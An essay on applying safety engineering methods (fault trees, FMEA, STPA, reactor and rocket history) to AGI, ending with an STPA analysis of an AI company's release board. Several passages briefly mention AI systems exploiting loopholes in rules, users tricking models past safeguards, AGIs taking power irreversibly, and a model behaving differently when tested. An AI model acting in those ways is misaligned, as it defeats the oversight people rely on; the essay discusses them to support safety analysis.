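# Safety engineering for AGI, a technology with no reference design

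## What a reference design is and what safety engineers do with it

Safety engineering is the branch of engineering that tries to keep reactors, aircraft, chemical plants and other machines from killing people or wrecking property. Most of its methods start from a description of the machine. An engineer takes the drawings, asks what each part does and how it might stop doing it, and works out what would follow. A reference design is a description good enough for that job: it sets out a system's parts, workings and intended function in enough detail for someone to analyse the system before anyone builds it. (Electronics firms use the phrase more narrowly, for a sample circuit that they publish for customers to copy.)

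Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build one, but there is no agreed design for it, so an engineer who wants to analyse it in the usual way has trouble getting started. How much trouble depends on how much the usual methods rely on having a design.

### Three degrees of design

"Design" can mean anything from an equation on a blackboard to a list of every cable in a building, and an engineer can do very different things with each.

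The least that engineers can have is a known physical principle with no design. This is the first step on the nine-step scale of technology readiness in NASA's (2023) systems engineering rules. At this step, researchers have observed and published the basic principles, perhaps with some supporting equations. A physicist who knows that a uranium nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, can already calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium holds and warn that the waste will be radioactive. But the physicist can't work out what happens when a valve sticks, because no one has designed the valve yet.

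The next stage is a concept with named parts: a core, a coolant loop, some pumps and a building to hold them. This stage starts at NASA's step two, when someone has formulated a concept or an application but has no experimental proof or detailed analysis to support it. Engineers then compare feasible concepts and define one system. Once the parts have names, rough safety work can begin. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes a "preliminary hazard analysis", in which a team identifies dangerous components, such as a fuel tank, and asks what events could turn each danger into an accident. The handbook advises doing this as early as possible, because late design changes are expensive. Where nobody has failure data for the new parts, analysts can use figures from older equipment to estimate a range.

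The fullest degree is a detailed design that its makers have fixed for review. Fixing the design matters as much as detailing it, because a review can't finish while the design keeps changing. NASA's engineers "baseline" a document by putting it under formal control, after which every change needs approval. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual from the US nuclear regulator, explains that if engineers change a design because of what an analysis found, they have a new system, which needs its own analysis.

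US reactor licensing shows how much detail a reviewer can ask for. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) defines a "standard design" as one that is complete enough to certify and that builders can use at many sites without repeating the review. The Code's *Contents of applications; technical information* requires the applicant to submit an "essentially complete" plant design, leaving out only what depends on the site, such as the water intake. The application describes the reactor's intended use, maximum power, structures, systems and components, and includes a risk assessment specific to that design. The applicant can submit a representative concept for any part of the plant it does not want certified, provided the application specifies the requirements where that part meets the rest.

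### What safety work takes from a design

A safety engineer gets five things from a design, and the most basic is a boundary around the system under study. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a telephone on a desk. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet to hear from the far end of the house, the system is more or less the telephone. If the complaint is static on the line, the system includes the line out to the pole and perhaps well beyond it. The engineer also needs a limit on how detailed the analysis gets. Stamatelatos and colleagues find that analysts go into too much detail more often than too little. A valve, for example, can be broken down into over a hundred pieces, but failure data for those pieces are sparse or missing. Without a boundary, the engineer has nothing to work on, and Vesely and colleagues call it "completely futile" to analyse something that nobody can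 clearly identify.

The engineer also has to know what the system is for, because its purpose determines what counts as a failure and how to calculate the probability of one. Suppose a pipe carries water from a source through two valves in a row. If the system is meant to deliver water, it fails if the source runs dry or either valve blocks the flow. If it is meant to hold water back, it fails only if the source releases water when it should not and both valves let it through.

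Then there are the parts and the ways each can fail, which engineers call failure modes. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through an example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An analyst who knows nothing more has to assume that any failure could bring the system down, and so estimates a 2 in 1,000 chance of system failure. But experience with this type of amplifier suggests that in 90% of failures the amplifier just stops working, and the other one carries on. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring down the whole system. The last 5% are spread over 28 other modes, which the analyst also counts as fatal, to be careful. The estimate drops tenfold, to 2 in 10,000, entirely because the analyst knows more about how the amplifiers fail.

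Parts also affect one another. A four-engine aircraft that loses one engine is in effect a different aircraft, with different landing characteristics. If it loses two, it could become any of six different aircraft, depending on which two fail. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements*, a separate set of US reactor rules, requires reactor designers to show that each safety feature works, taking into account interdependent effects throughout the plant.

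The fifth thing is a model for predicting behavior in real use from test results. Reactor engineers test components and scaled-down versions, then calculate how the full-sized plant would behave in conditions they would rather not create, such as a meltdown. NASA asks that a scaled-down test article be faithful enough to check the calculations that predict the full-scale system's behavior. Similarly, US reactor rules require applicants to qualify each computer code that simulates heat, fuel and nuclear reactions for the range of conditions in which they mean to use it. A code that is accurate at normal temperatures may be worthless at accident temperatures, and engineers need the design to know which temperatures to expect.

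### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose a reactor needs a flow of cooling water, and either of two electric pumps can provide it alone. In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that those responsible for a system have decided is unacceptable. Here the loss is a release of radioactive material. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Here the hazard is a hot core with no water moving through it.

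Each pump, when it has power, fails to run 1 time in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

One in a million sounds fine. Now suppose that both pumps draw on the same power supply, and that the supply is dead 1 time in 10,000. The chance of having no cooling becomes

0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, and the pumps have not changed at all.

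Engineers have two standard ways of catching this. The first is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the parts, writes down how each can fail, and traces each failure forward to its effect on the system.

| Part | Failure | Effect on cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A | Does not run | None; pump B provides the flow |
| Pump B | Does not run | None; pump A provides the flow |
| Power supply | Dead | Both pumps stop and cooling ends |

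The third row is the important one, and the analyst could fill it in only because the drawing showed the power supply. Someone who knew only that the plant had two pumps would have filled in two rows, written "none" in both, and found no problem. The method also covers only one fault at a time, so the table has no row for the case in which both pumps happen to fail together.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from the unwanted event, "no cooling water", and identifies its immediate causes, then the causes of those, until reaching basic failures for which someone has data. Logical gates join the levels. In this plant the top gate is an OR gate, because cooling stops if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail on their own. The second branch has an AND gate, because pump A and pump B both have to fail. The analyst then reads off the minimal cut sets, the smallest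 combinations of failures that produce the top event. Here they are {power supply} and {pump A, pump B}. Multiplying the probabilities within each set and adding the results gives very nearly the same 1 in 10,000 as before.

Engineers also use the tree to decide where to spend money. Buying pumps that are ten times as reliable cuts the probability of the second set to 1 in 100 million but leaves the total at about 1 in 10,000. If each pump has its own supply instead, the chance that a given pump or its supply fails is about 1.1 in 1,000. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 1.2 in a million, more than eighty times lower than the original total.

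An electrician with the wiring diagram could spot the shared supply in a minute, but a team would struggle to find it by testing. Testing the pumps on a workbench would not reveal it, because each would keep failing 1 time in 1,000 however long the trial lasted. Running the installed pair would eventually expose the problem, but the team would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure, and might not guess the cause when it happened.

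Some dependencies do not show on any wiring diagram. Two pumps from the same factory may have the same flaw, or the same technician may have fitted both of them wrongly. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term "common cause failure" only for dependencies like these, which the analyst has not drawn into the fault tree. They treat a shared power supply separately, as a functional dependency. In their example, three redundant parts each fail 1 time in 1,000. All three fail together 1 time in a billion if they are independent, but 1 time in 100,000 if 1% of failures come from a cause that affects all three. In the two-pump plant, after the engineers have separated the power supplies, the same 1% adds 1 in 100,000 to a total of 1.2 in a million, so the common cause now accounts for most of the risk. The 1% has to come from records of how similar equipment has failed, so even a complete design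 is not enough to estimate the risk. A fault tree also contains only the faults that its author thought realistic.

### Deciding what is safe enough

FMEA and fault trees are two forms of hazard analysis, any systematic search for the ways a system can reach a hazard. The second pump is a safeguard, a measure that makes a loss less likely or less severe. To decide whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough, the engineer also needs a risk criterion, a stated limit on how likely or severe harm may be before the system counts as unacceptable.

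The Code of Federal Regulations sets a concrete safety criterion for reactors. The applicant must assume that an accident has already released radioactive material from the core into the containment, the structure around it. From the containment's expected leak rate and the assumed weather at the site, the applicant then calculates the dose to a person standing at the edge of the plant's exclusion area. That dose may not exceed 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) in any two-hour period after the release starts. The limit is a single number, but checking a plant against it requires the leak rate, which comes from the design.

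Engineers often gather all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the cooling plant, the claim might be that cooling fails less than once in 50,000 demands. The fault tree would supply the argument, and the evidence would include the pump test records and the drawings that show separate power supplies. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that in established industries engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. On that view, a good test result just before launch is one piece of evidence among many.

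### How a current AI model comes into being

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, developers first choose an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The architecture contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out more or less random. Developers set these through training, not by hand. A program has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text, and developers usually then train the model further on example answers and on tasks that a person or another program can grade. The finished model is a file of numbers that its owner can read and copy exactly, but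 the numbers have no labels showing what each one is for. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour continues to vary with the wording of a request, later training and the software built around it.

People who want to manage the risks of such systems, and of AGI after them, have proposed several substitutes for a design. One is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a system requires stronger safeguards. Another is the conditional commitment, a promise by a developer or government to take a stated action if a stated trigger occurs. A third is the design-agnostic requirement, a safety requirement worded generally enough to apply whatever the system consists of and however it works.

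## Whether AGI lacks what fission, fusion and spaceflight had

People who propose these substitutes often start from an oversimplified historical comparison, in which the builders of the first reactors, rockets and fusion machines had designs to analyse before anything ran and the builders of AGI have none. Physicists had a good design for the first large reactor, but it still stopped within two days of starting up, for a reason almost no one expected. Fusion researchers never agreed on one design. The claim that AGI has no design could also mean several things, some more clearly true than others.

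### The first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set into them at regular intervals. The graphite slows the neutrons released when a nucleus splits, which makes them more likely to split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

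The team calculated values for k before they built a reactor. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Atomic Archive), the US government's official report of 1945, says they had studied each of the pile's three main arrangements of uranium and graphite in separate experiments. From these they calculated that k in an infinitely large pile would be 1.07 for the arrangement with uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for the two with uranium oxide. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so they also had to work out how big it would need to be for k to reach 1.

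The pile became critical (able to sustain a reaction) at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. This was a large error in an unwelcome direction, because a pile that becomes critical early may do so while people are still stacking bricks.

The team caught the error because they took measurements as they built. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and each morning they measured its radioactivity, A. If the materials were only just good enough to sustain a reaction at infinite size, A would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, A rises towards infinity as the pile nears its critical size, so R²/A falls towards zero. The team plotted R²/A against the number of finished layers and extended the line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would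 go critical.

They also knew how to stop the reaction. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, and any one of several cadmium strips was enough to hold the pile below critical. With every strip out, k was only about 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took roughly 1,155 generations (ln 2 / 0.0006) to double. A small share of the neutrons emerge late, which slows the growth further. With a rod one centimetre past the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double. Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments during the start-up, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*.

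The engineering around this physics was rougher. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes a man standing by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile, and a squad on a platform ready to pour a cadmium solution over it. The pile had no radiation shielding or cooling, and it stood in a squash court in the middle of a large city. A modern reactor licensing office would accept none of this, but Fermi did have a known principle, a concept with named parts, a way to turn the pile off, and a theory good enough for him to correct as he went along.

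### Rockets and fusion

Spaceflight had less to go on, for longer. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass when full of fuel and m₁ is its mass when empty. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the full rocket has to weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one (ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up), which is hard but possible. If gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is about 73,000, which is hopeless. As Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could power such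 a rocket and gunpowder could not, 41 years before any rocket reached space.

Designs followed slowly. Tsiolkovsky sketched a ship with tanks of liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the American physicist Robert Goddard patented multi-stage and liquid-fuelled rockets in 1914 and flew a liquid-fuelled one in 1926. An engineer in 1903 could have used the rocket equation to rule out most fuels, but not to list the ways an engine might explode.

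Fusion researchers had a target and too many designs. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's Harwell laboratory, worked out what any machine would have to achieve to get useful energy from fusing light nuclei. His argument is an energy budget. Take a hot gas of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, with n nuclei per cubic metre at temperature T. Nuclei have to meet in pairs to fuse, so fusion heats the gas at a rate that depends on n². The gas holds an amount of heat that depends on nT, and it loses that heat over a typical time τ. In the version of the criterion for a gas that keeps itself hot, heating has to match losses:

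(n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E ≥ 3nk_BT / τ

which rearranges to

nτ ≥ 12k_BT / (⟨σv⟩E)

⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, E is the energy each fusion leaves in the gas, and the constant k_B converts temperature into energy. At about 300 million degrees, the right-hand side is roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre.

Lawson's inequality does not depend on the design of the machine. Engineers can satisfy it with a thin gas that magnets hold for several seconds, or with a speck of fuel crushed to an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second. Lyman Spitzer at Princeton proposed the stellarator, a twisted magnetic ring, in 1951, and Soviet physicists developed the tokamak, a ring with a strong electric current running through the gas, in the same decade. Other groups squeezed the gas with its own current or trapped it between magnetic "mirrors". In December 2022,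 the US National Ignition Facility became the first machine to get more energy out of the fuel than it had delivered to the target. It used lasers, which nobody had built when Lawson did his calculations.

The claim that these technologies had a reference design is loosely true of fission and less true of fusion and spaceflight. But all three had a formula that linked measurable quantities to the result people cared about, and researchers could trust that formula for machines that had not been built yet.

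### What the physicists missed at Hanford

Even with a design, engineers still had things to find out. The next large step after Chicago was a set of reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for bombs. Chicago Pile-1 normally ran at half a watt, and at 200 watts for brief periods. As the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* explains, the pile offered little guidance on cooling or shielding, so the chemical company DuPont and the Chicago scientists built an intermediate reactor, X-10 in Tennessee, for 1,000 kilowatts. The Hanford design was for 250,000 kilowatts, and there was no time to build another pilot plant in between, according to the Nuclear Museum.

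The first Hanford reactor, B Reactor, ran well for about three hours after midnight on 27 September 1944, at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. Then the power began to fall. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the complete shutdown to the evening of the 28th, though some accounts date it a day earlier. By the next morning the reaction had started again. It rose to its previous level, then fell once more.

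The cause was xenon-135. Splitting uranium produces radioactive iodine, which decays into xenon-135. This xenon absorbs neutrons extremely well, so as it built up in the running reactor, it stopped the reaction. The xenon then decayed over some hours, and the reaction could restart.

The physicist John Wheeler had worried about something like this beforehand. Physicists measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons in barns. In Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with Wheeler, recalls that the highest value known at the time was about 50,000 barns. Wheeler had calculated that the reactor could tolerate a fission product of up to about 150,000 barns. The value for xenon-135 was about 3.5 million, which Babcock called "completely unheard of, and unpredicted." It was 70 times the record and 23 times Wheeler's limit.

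Spare fuel channels rescued the project. The physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 channels, and the engineers had built 2,004. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalled that the reactor settled at a steady power with about 1,950 of them loaded, which used about 450 of the 504 spares. If the engineers had added a quarter instead of a third, the reactor would have had only 1,875 channels, which was too few. According to Atomic Archive, some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious. The participants disagree about who deserves the credit. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who was following normal practice in chemical engineering, while Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits George Graves and Crawford Greenewalt.

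Bankoff also points out that the calculation of 1,500 channels was nearly right for a reactor at close to zero power, where the physicists had taken their measurements. It was wrong at high power, where xenon builds up faster than it decays. This is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which a system is tested and those in which it is used. The physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled in *The Control Room* that X-10 had shown some odd behaviour that might have pointed to a poison, but nobody could prove it.

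A failure table drawn up from a parts list would probably not have helped, because xenon was not a part. But having a design let the engineers include extra fuel channels as a margin without knowing what the margin was for. The physicists also understood the rest of the reactor so well that they could identify the cause within days from the timing of the decline. They were lucky that xenon stopped the reaction. If some unknown fission product had sped it up by as much, extra fuel channels would have made things worse.

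### Three things that AGI might lack

Fermi had an architecture, a specification and a theory, and it helps to ask about each of them separately for AGI.

The Chicago pile's architecture was a lattice of uranium in graphite with slots for cadmium. A specification defines correct behaviour, which for the pile meant that k, the neutron multiplication factor, should rise slightly above 1 when the operators wanted a reaction and fall below 1 when they didn't. A theory predicts what the system will do in untested conditions, as the theory of neutrons did for each new layer of bricks. A project can have some of these without the others. Fusion researchers had a clear specification but no agreed architecture. At Hanford, the architecture and specification were fine, but the theory was incomplete.

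AI developers have the beginnings of a theory. They can estimate how much better a model will get at predicting text as they train it for longer on more data. But nobody has a formula for using those estimates to predict what the model will do when it has money to spend and staff to direct, which is what a safety engineer would want to know.

### Whether today's models are already the design

One view is that the architecture of AGI is already known, because people are using an early version of it. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, in 2017. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety assumes that the current approach will continue, and bases its safety plans on that assumption. Progress up to the end of 2026 supports this view, as developers have kept making large gains with models of this general kind. The best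 models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm before he turned to AGI safety full time in 2021. In the discussion under his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he says that an AI able to found and run companies on its own for years probably won't be a large language model, because such models have trouble with very long inputs and don't keep learning from experience the way people do.

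Recent progress counts against anyone who expected language models to stall early, but it doesn't show whether something better will replace them. One commenter on the essay suggests that language models might reach AGI first and then help invent their replacement. If they used a great deal of energy, one of the first jobs people gave them would be to design a more efficient architecture. This is speculation, but the incentive is real, and Epoch AI finds it "quite plausible" that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. A safety plan that works only for transformers might then soon be obsolete.

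Even if today's architecture lasts, a safety engineer can't learn much from it about which part of a model does what. A developer can say how many layers the model has and how each one combines its inputs, but most of what the model does depends on its weights, which aren't labelled by function.

### Byrnes and Achiam on writing a specification

The argument over specification is older than the essay. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, and that rejecting those practices wholesale was a remarkably dumb mistake for smart people to make. In 2022 Achiam asked for an actual specification, with hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for different areas of application.

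Byrnes is one of the people Achiam was criticising, but he thinks highly of the practices. Some of his former colleagues built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat, vibration and radiation but not inside the sun's atmosphere, and it worked the first time. According to Byrnes, engineers can do this because they know exactly what the device has to do and what conditions it will meet, and because they have models that link component tolerances to the performance of the whole device. They also design their tests to produce many measurements to compare with those models, so they can notice if a device passes a test while drawing twice the expected current.

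His objection begins with what people will want AGI for. Jeff Bezos made about $250 billion by founding and running Amazon, so the owner of a human-level AGI has an obvious reason to tell it to do something similar. An engineer can specify that a sensor must report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with limited noise and drift, but nobody can specify what the company-founding AGI should be doing on a given day. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because people had not invented the idea yet. Byrnes argues that the AGI's value comes from working out what to do, since an owner who could write out all the right actions in advance would hardly need it.

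That argument depends on people building and using AGI in this open-ended way. The specification would be easier to write for narrower jobs. Another commenter gives the example of an AI that only writes mathematical proofs, which a program can check. Byrnes replies that there is an enormous amount of money in open-ended AGI, so somebody will pursue it. He is probably right about the incentive, although regulators and insurers also have some say in which machines people may run.

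Some evidence supports Achiam too. As one reply to the essay points out, AI companies already write very long specifications for their current models, covering how to respond to requests for bioweapons or medical advice and to questions about whether the model is conscious. These documents get longer as the models get more capable. So people can clearly write a specification of behaviour, at least for a chatbot. But these documents lack the other half of what Achiam asked for. A bridge designer who specifies a maximum sway can calculate the sway from the steel and the wind, whereas a developer who writes "refuse to help with bioweapons" has to train the model and test it to find out whether it refuses.

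### Specifying only what must not happen

It might be enough to specify what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, without specifying how to run Amazon. This is closer to ordinary safety engineering than the sensor example is. The engineer with the two cooling pumps only had to specify that the core must never be hot with no water moving through it, and did not have to say how to run a profitable power station.

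Byrnes replies that no one knows how to do the rest of the engineering for "don't break the law" either. Engineers have no model that lets them predict firmly, from an AI system's components, that it will obey. He argues that a long list of prohibitions would not help. If the developers want the AGI to follow the letter of the list, a clever system that is trying to get things done will find loopholes, however long the list is. If they want it to follow the spirit, they may as well write one line, "Don't do bad things," because getting a system to follow the spirit of its rules reliably is just as hard with one rule as with 300 pages.

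Byrnes's point about loopholes is convincing, but the other half of the argument is a little hasty. People disagree about what counts as a bad thing, and a long document full of examples can settle some of those disagreements for both the system and whoever grades it. Courts do something similar with vague laws. But that only improves the specification. The developers would still need a reason to believe that the system will follow it in situations unlike the ones they tested, and Byrnes is right that a document of any length can't provide one.

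### Whether gradual progress makes up for missing theory

Another objection is that deep understanding is helpful but not necessary. If AI improves gradually, developers can release each version, see what goes wrong and fix it. Plenty of useful technology was developed this way.

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works when people can run unlimited cheap tests of the exact thing they care about, but he denies that they can do so with AGI. Developers can test an AGI in a closed environment where it can do no harm, but they cannot safely test what happens when millions of AGIs are at large, learning continually, inventing technologies and able to take power irreversibly if they want to. There will be a first time for that however slowly the technology arrives. He compares relying on step-by-step testing to setting off larger and larger nuclear bombs to find out whether one might ignite the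 atmosphere.

A commenter disagreed and proposed that engineers aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single run of a model against certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes replied that a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track might work 10% of the time, or not at all, in cold rain at high speed. He thinks language models are much better at being reliable in one setting than at being robust to a change of setting. Despite years of work, users can still trick every model into breaking its rules.

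The reactors offer some support to both sides. At Chicago, going gradually worked. The team took a reading after adding each layer and could see the critical point coming well before they reached it, but only because they knew from theory to plot R²/A and that the line would hit zero at that point. At Hanford, engineers had gone from half a watt to 1,000 kilowatts to 250,000 kilowatts, and the smaller reactors had given no clear warning about xenon, a surprise that turned out to be survivable.

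A gradual approach to AGI would be much more reassuring if developers could track a quantity that moved predictably towards the point of danger, or if they had good reason to think they could still respond after the first serious failure. Such a quantity would be part of the missing theory. Whether developers could still respond depends partly on the world outside the AI system, such as how much people have handed over to it by then.

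Another commenter noted that a data centre will hold many copies of an AI, and hoped that if 99.9% of them behave well, they can restrain the rest. This is redundancy, and it has the same weakness as the two pumps. Copies of one model share the same weights, so whatever misleads one may well mislead all of them at once. Mixing models from different developers might help, to the extent that the developers trained them differently.

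Byrnes suspects that the specification and tests would have to be about an AGI's motives or disposition, since no one can list its actions, but he writes "I don't know!" about how to do that. He also thinks that the AI companies lack the culture and time for this kind of engineering, and mostly lack the desire. His position and Achiam's are closer than the insults suggest, because both want AGI to meet the standard of high-reliability engineering. They disagree about how far a specification would get developers towards that standard. Achiam thinks it would get them most of the way, while Byrnes thinks the hard part comes after it is written.

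### Reasoning about machines that nobody can build yet

Tsiolkovsky had no rocket to test and still reached a correct and useful conclusion. Epoch AI uses his work as an example of exploratory engineering, which means working out a detailed and plausible route to a machine beyond current technology. Another example is Arthur C. Clarke, who saw that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before it happened. More ambitiously, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe, added a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that humanity could within decades launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe.

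Work like this can show that a technology is possible under known physics, and sometimes that a particular route to it is impossible, as with gunpowder. It does not show when anyone will build it. Epoch AI also admits that it picked successful examples and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures.

Another limit is that exploratory engineering is much better at producing warnings than assurances of safety. Finding one route to harm is enough to show that a danger is real, but showing that a machine is safe requires dealing with every route, including those that depend on details nobody has settled yet.

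Epoch AI proposes applying the method to what AI systems might build and treating the AI itself as an assumption. An analyst might assume that each AI can do any remote worker's job and needs about as much computing power as one high-end chip provides, then estimate how long a large number of them would take to develop some technology. Damon Binder has done this for energy, and found that a minimal solar power system that abundant robot workers could build could double in size on a timescale of weeks.

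Setting a lower bound on what an AI could do does not require knowing how it works. Suppose someone showed that a billion AIs, each as good as a top human expert, could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years. A billion smarter ones surely could as well, whatever their architecture. The reverse does not follow, since smarter AIs might succeed where the expert-level ones could not. This reasoning also covers only what such systems could do, and nobody has an equation for predicting what they would choose to do that is comparable to Tsiolkovsky's for rockets.

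### Two imaginary systems

Nobody knows which architecture AGI will have, so it is useful to try out each safety method on two imaginary AGI systems with specific architectures.

System A is a larger successor to today's models, trained in much the same way. After release, its weights stay the same until its developers put out a new version.

System B's developers recently invented its architecture, and few people outside the company understand it. The system needs far less computation to train than today's leading models. It also keeps learning after release, so its weights change as it works.

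| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Familiar, but larger | New |
| Computation for training | More than for any earlier model | Far less than for today's leading models |
| Weights after release | Fixed until the next version | Change as the system works |
| Experience with similar systems | Years of it, all with smaller models | Almost none |

As at Hanford, developers have spent years closely studying smaller versions of System A, but something may appear at full size that those versions did not reveal. System B has the same problem and has not had those years of study. Two copies of System B that were identical at release may also behave differently a month later because one has been working in a hospital and the other at a bank.

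## Hazard analysis that starts from losses instead of parts

An engineer drawing up a failure table for System A, the larger successor to today's models, would get stuck on the first row. The obvious parts to list are the model's layers, which only do arithmetic. If the model outputs instructions for making a poison, every layer has probably computed correctly, so the engineer has no failure to record. The engineer could instead list the whole model as one part, with "gives harmful answers" as its failure, but that row would fit every model and wouldn't help anyone prevent the harm.

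Engineers met a milder form of this problem in ordinary software. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. The software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but the legs also set off the sensors when they unfolded. This was normal behaviour that nobody had put in the software requirements, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground even though no part had failed.

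Leveson and Thomas argue that analysing parts separately works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can examine the interactions between parts one pair at a time. Pumps and valves meet these conditions closely enough, but the layers of a language model don't, because the effect of one layer's output depends on all the later layers.

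### The four stages of STPA

Leveson and Thomas developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems like the lander. They treat safety as keeping a system within limits, so the analyst asks who or what is supposed to keep it there and how that could go wrong, with or without a broken part.

In the first stage, the analyst names the losses and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard has to describe a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together. "Brake failure" is a cause rather than a hazard, and an analyst who lists causes this early tends to overlook others. Each hazard implies a requirement to prevent it, such as keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart.

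In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the commands they give, the things they control and the feedback they get. It leaves out physical connections such as wiring. A controller can be a person, a committee or a program. Each one acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. That picture can be wrong, as when a pilot thinks a descending plane is climbing. The analyst can start with one controller, one command and one thing to control, and Leveson and Thomas recommend starting before the detailed design decisions are made.

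In the third stage, analysts ask whether each command could lead to a hazard if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. For an aircraft's automatic brakes, the four dangers might be not braking on landing, braking during take-off, braking too late after touchdown, and releasing the brakes while the plane is still moving fast.

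In the last stage, the analyst traces the causes by asking why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not take effect. The controller may have broken down, or followed a bad rule or a bad order from a higher-level controller. Often its model of the situation was wrong because feedback was missing, late or misread.

### A release board

Suppose an AI company has a release board that can approve a new model, delay it, or withdraw one already in use. A testing team tells the board what the model can do, a safeguards team tells it which protections are ready, and a support team hears from customers.

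The analyst starts with three losses:

- People die or suffer serious injury.
- People permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down an AI system.
- A hospital or other essential service loses an AI system that it depends on.

The third loss is there because otherwise withdrawing a model would always look safe. It would need a hazard of its own, but a single hazard that leads to the first two is enough to show the method: *a model is in use whose abilities go beyond what its safeguards can handle.*

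The board has three commands, so the four questions produce up to twelve cases. Here are four of them.

| Problem with the command | Unsafe decision | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The board does not withdraw a model after users find a way around its safeguards | The support team has the reports but no way to get them to the board |
| Given wrongly | The board approves a model with a dangerous ability that its safeguards do not cover | The testers looked for the ability and did not find it |
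| Mistimed | The board approves a model before its safeguards are running | The board's checklist marks a safeguard as "done" once engineers have written it |
| Wrong duration | The board ends a delay before engineers have fixed the flaw behind it | The delay had a fixed end date, and nobody had to show that the fix worked |

Delaying too long can be just as bad. If the new version fixes a dangerous flaw in the one already on sale, each extra week of delay keeps the flawed version in use. A board that assumes delay is safe could easily miss this.

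The analyst didn't need to know how the model works internally to name the losses and hazard, draw the board and its teams, or ask the four questions. The company can also fix three of the four causes without that knowledge, by giving the support team a direct line to the board, changing what "done" means, and making the end of a delay depend on evidence.

The second row is harder. The testers may have missed the ability because they ran too few tests, because they asked in the wrong way, or because the model behaves differently when tested. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the company has to know something about how the model works to choose the right one.

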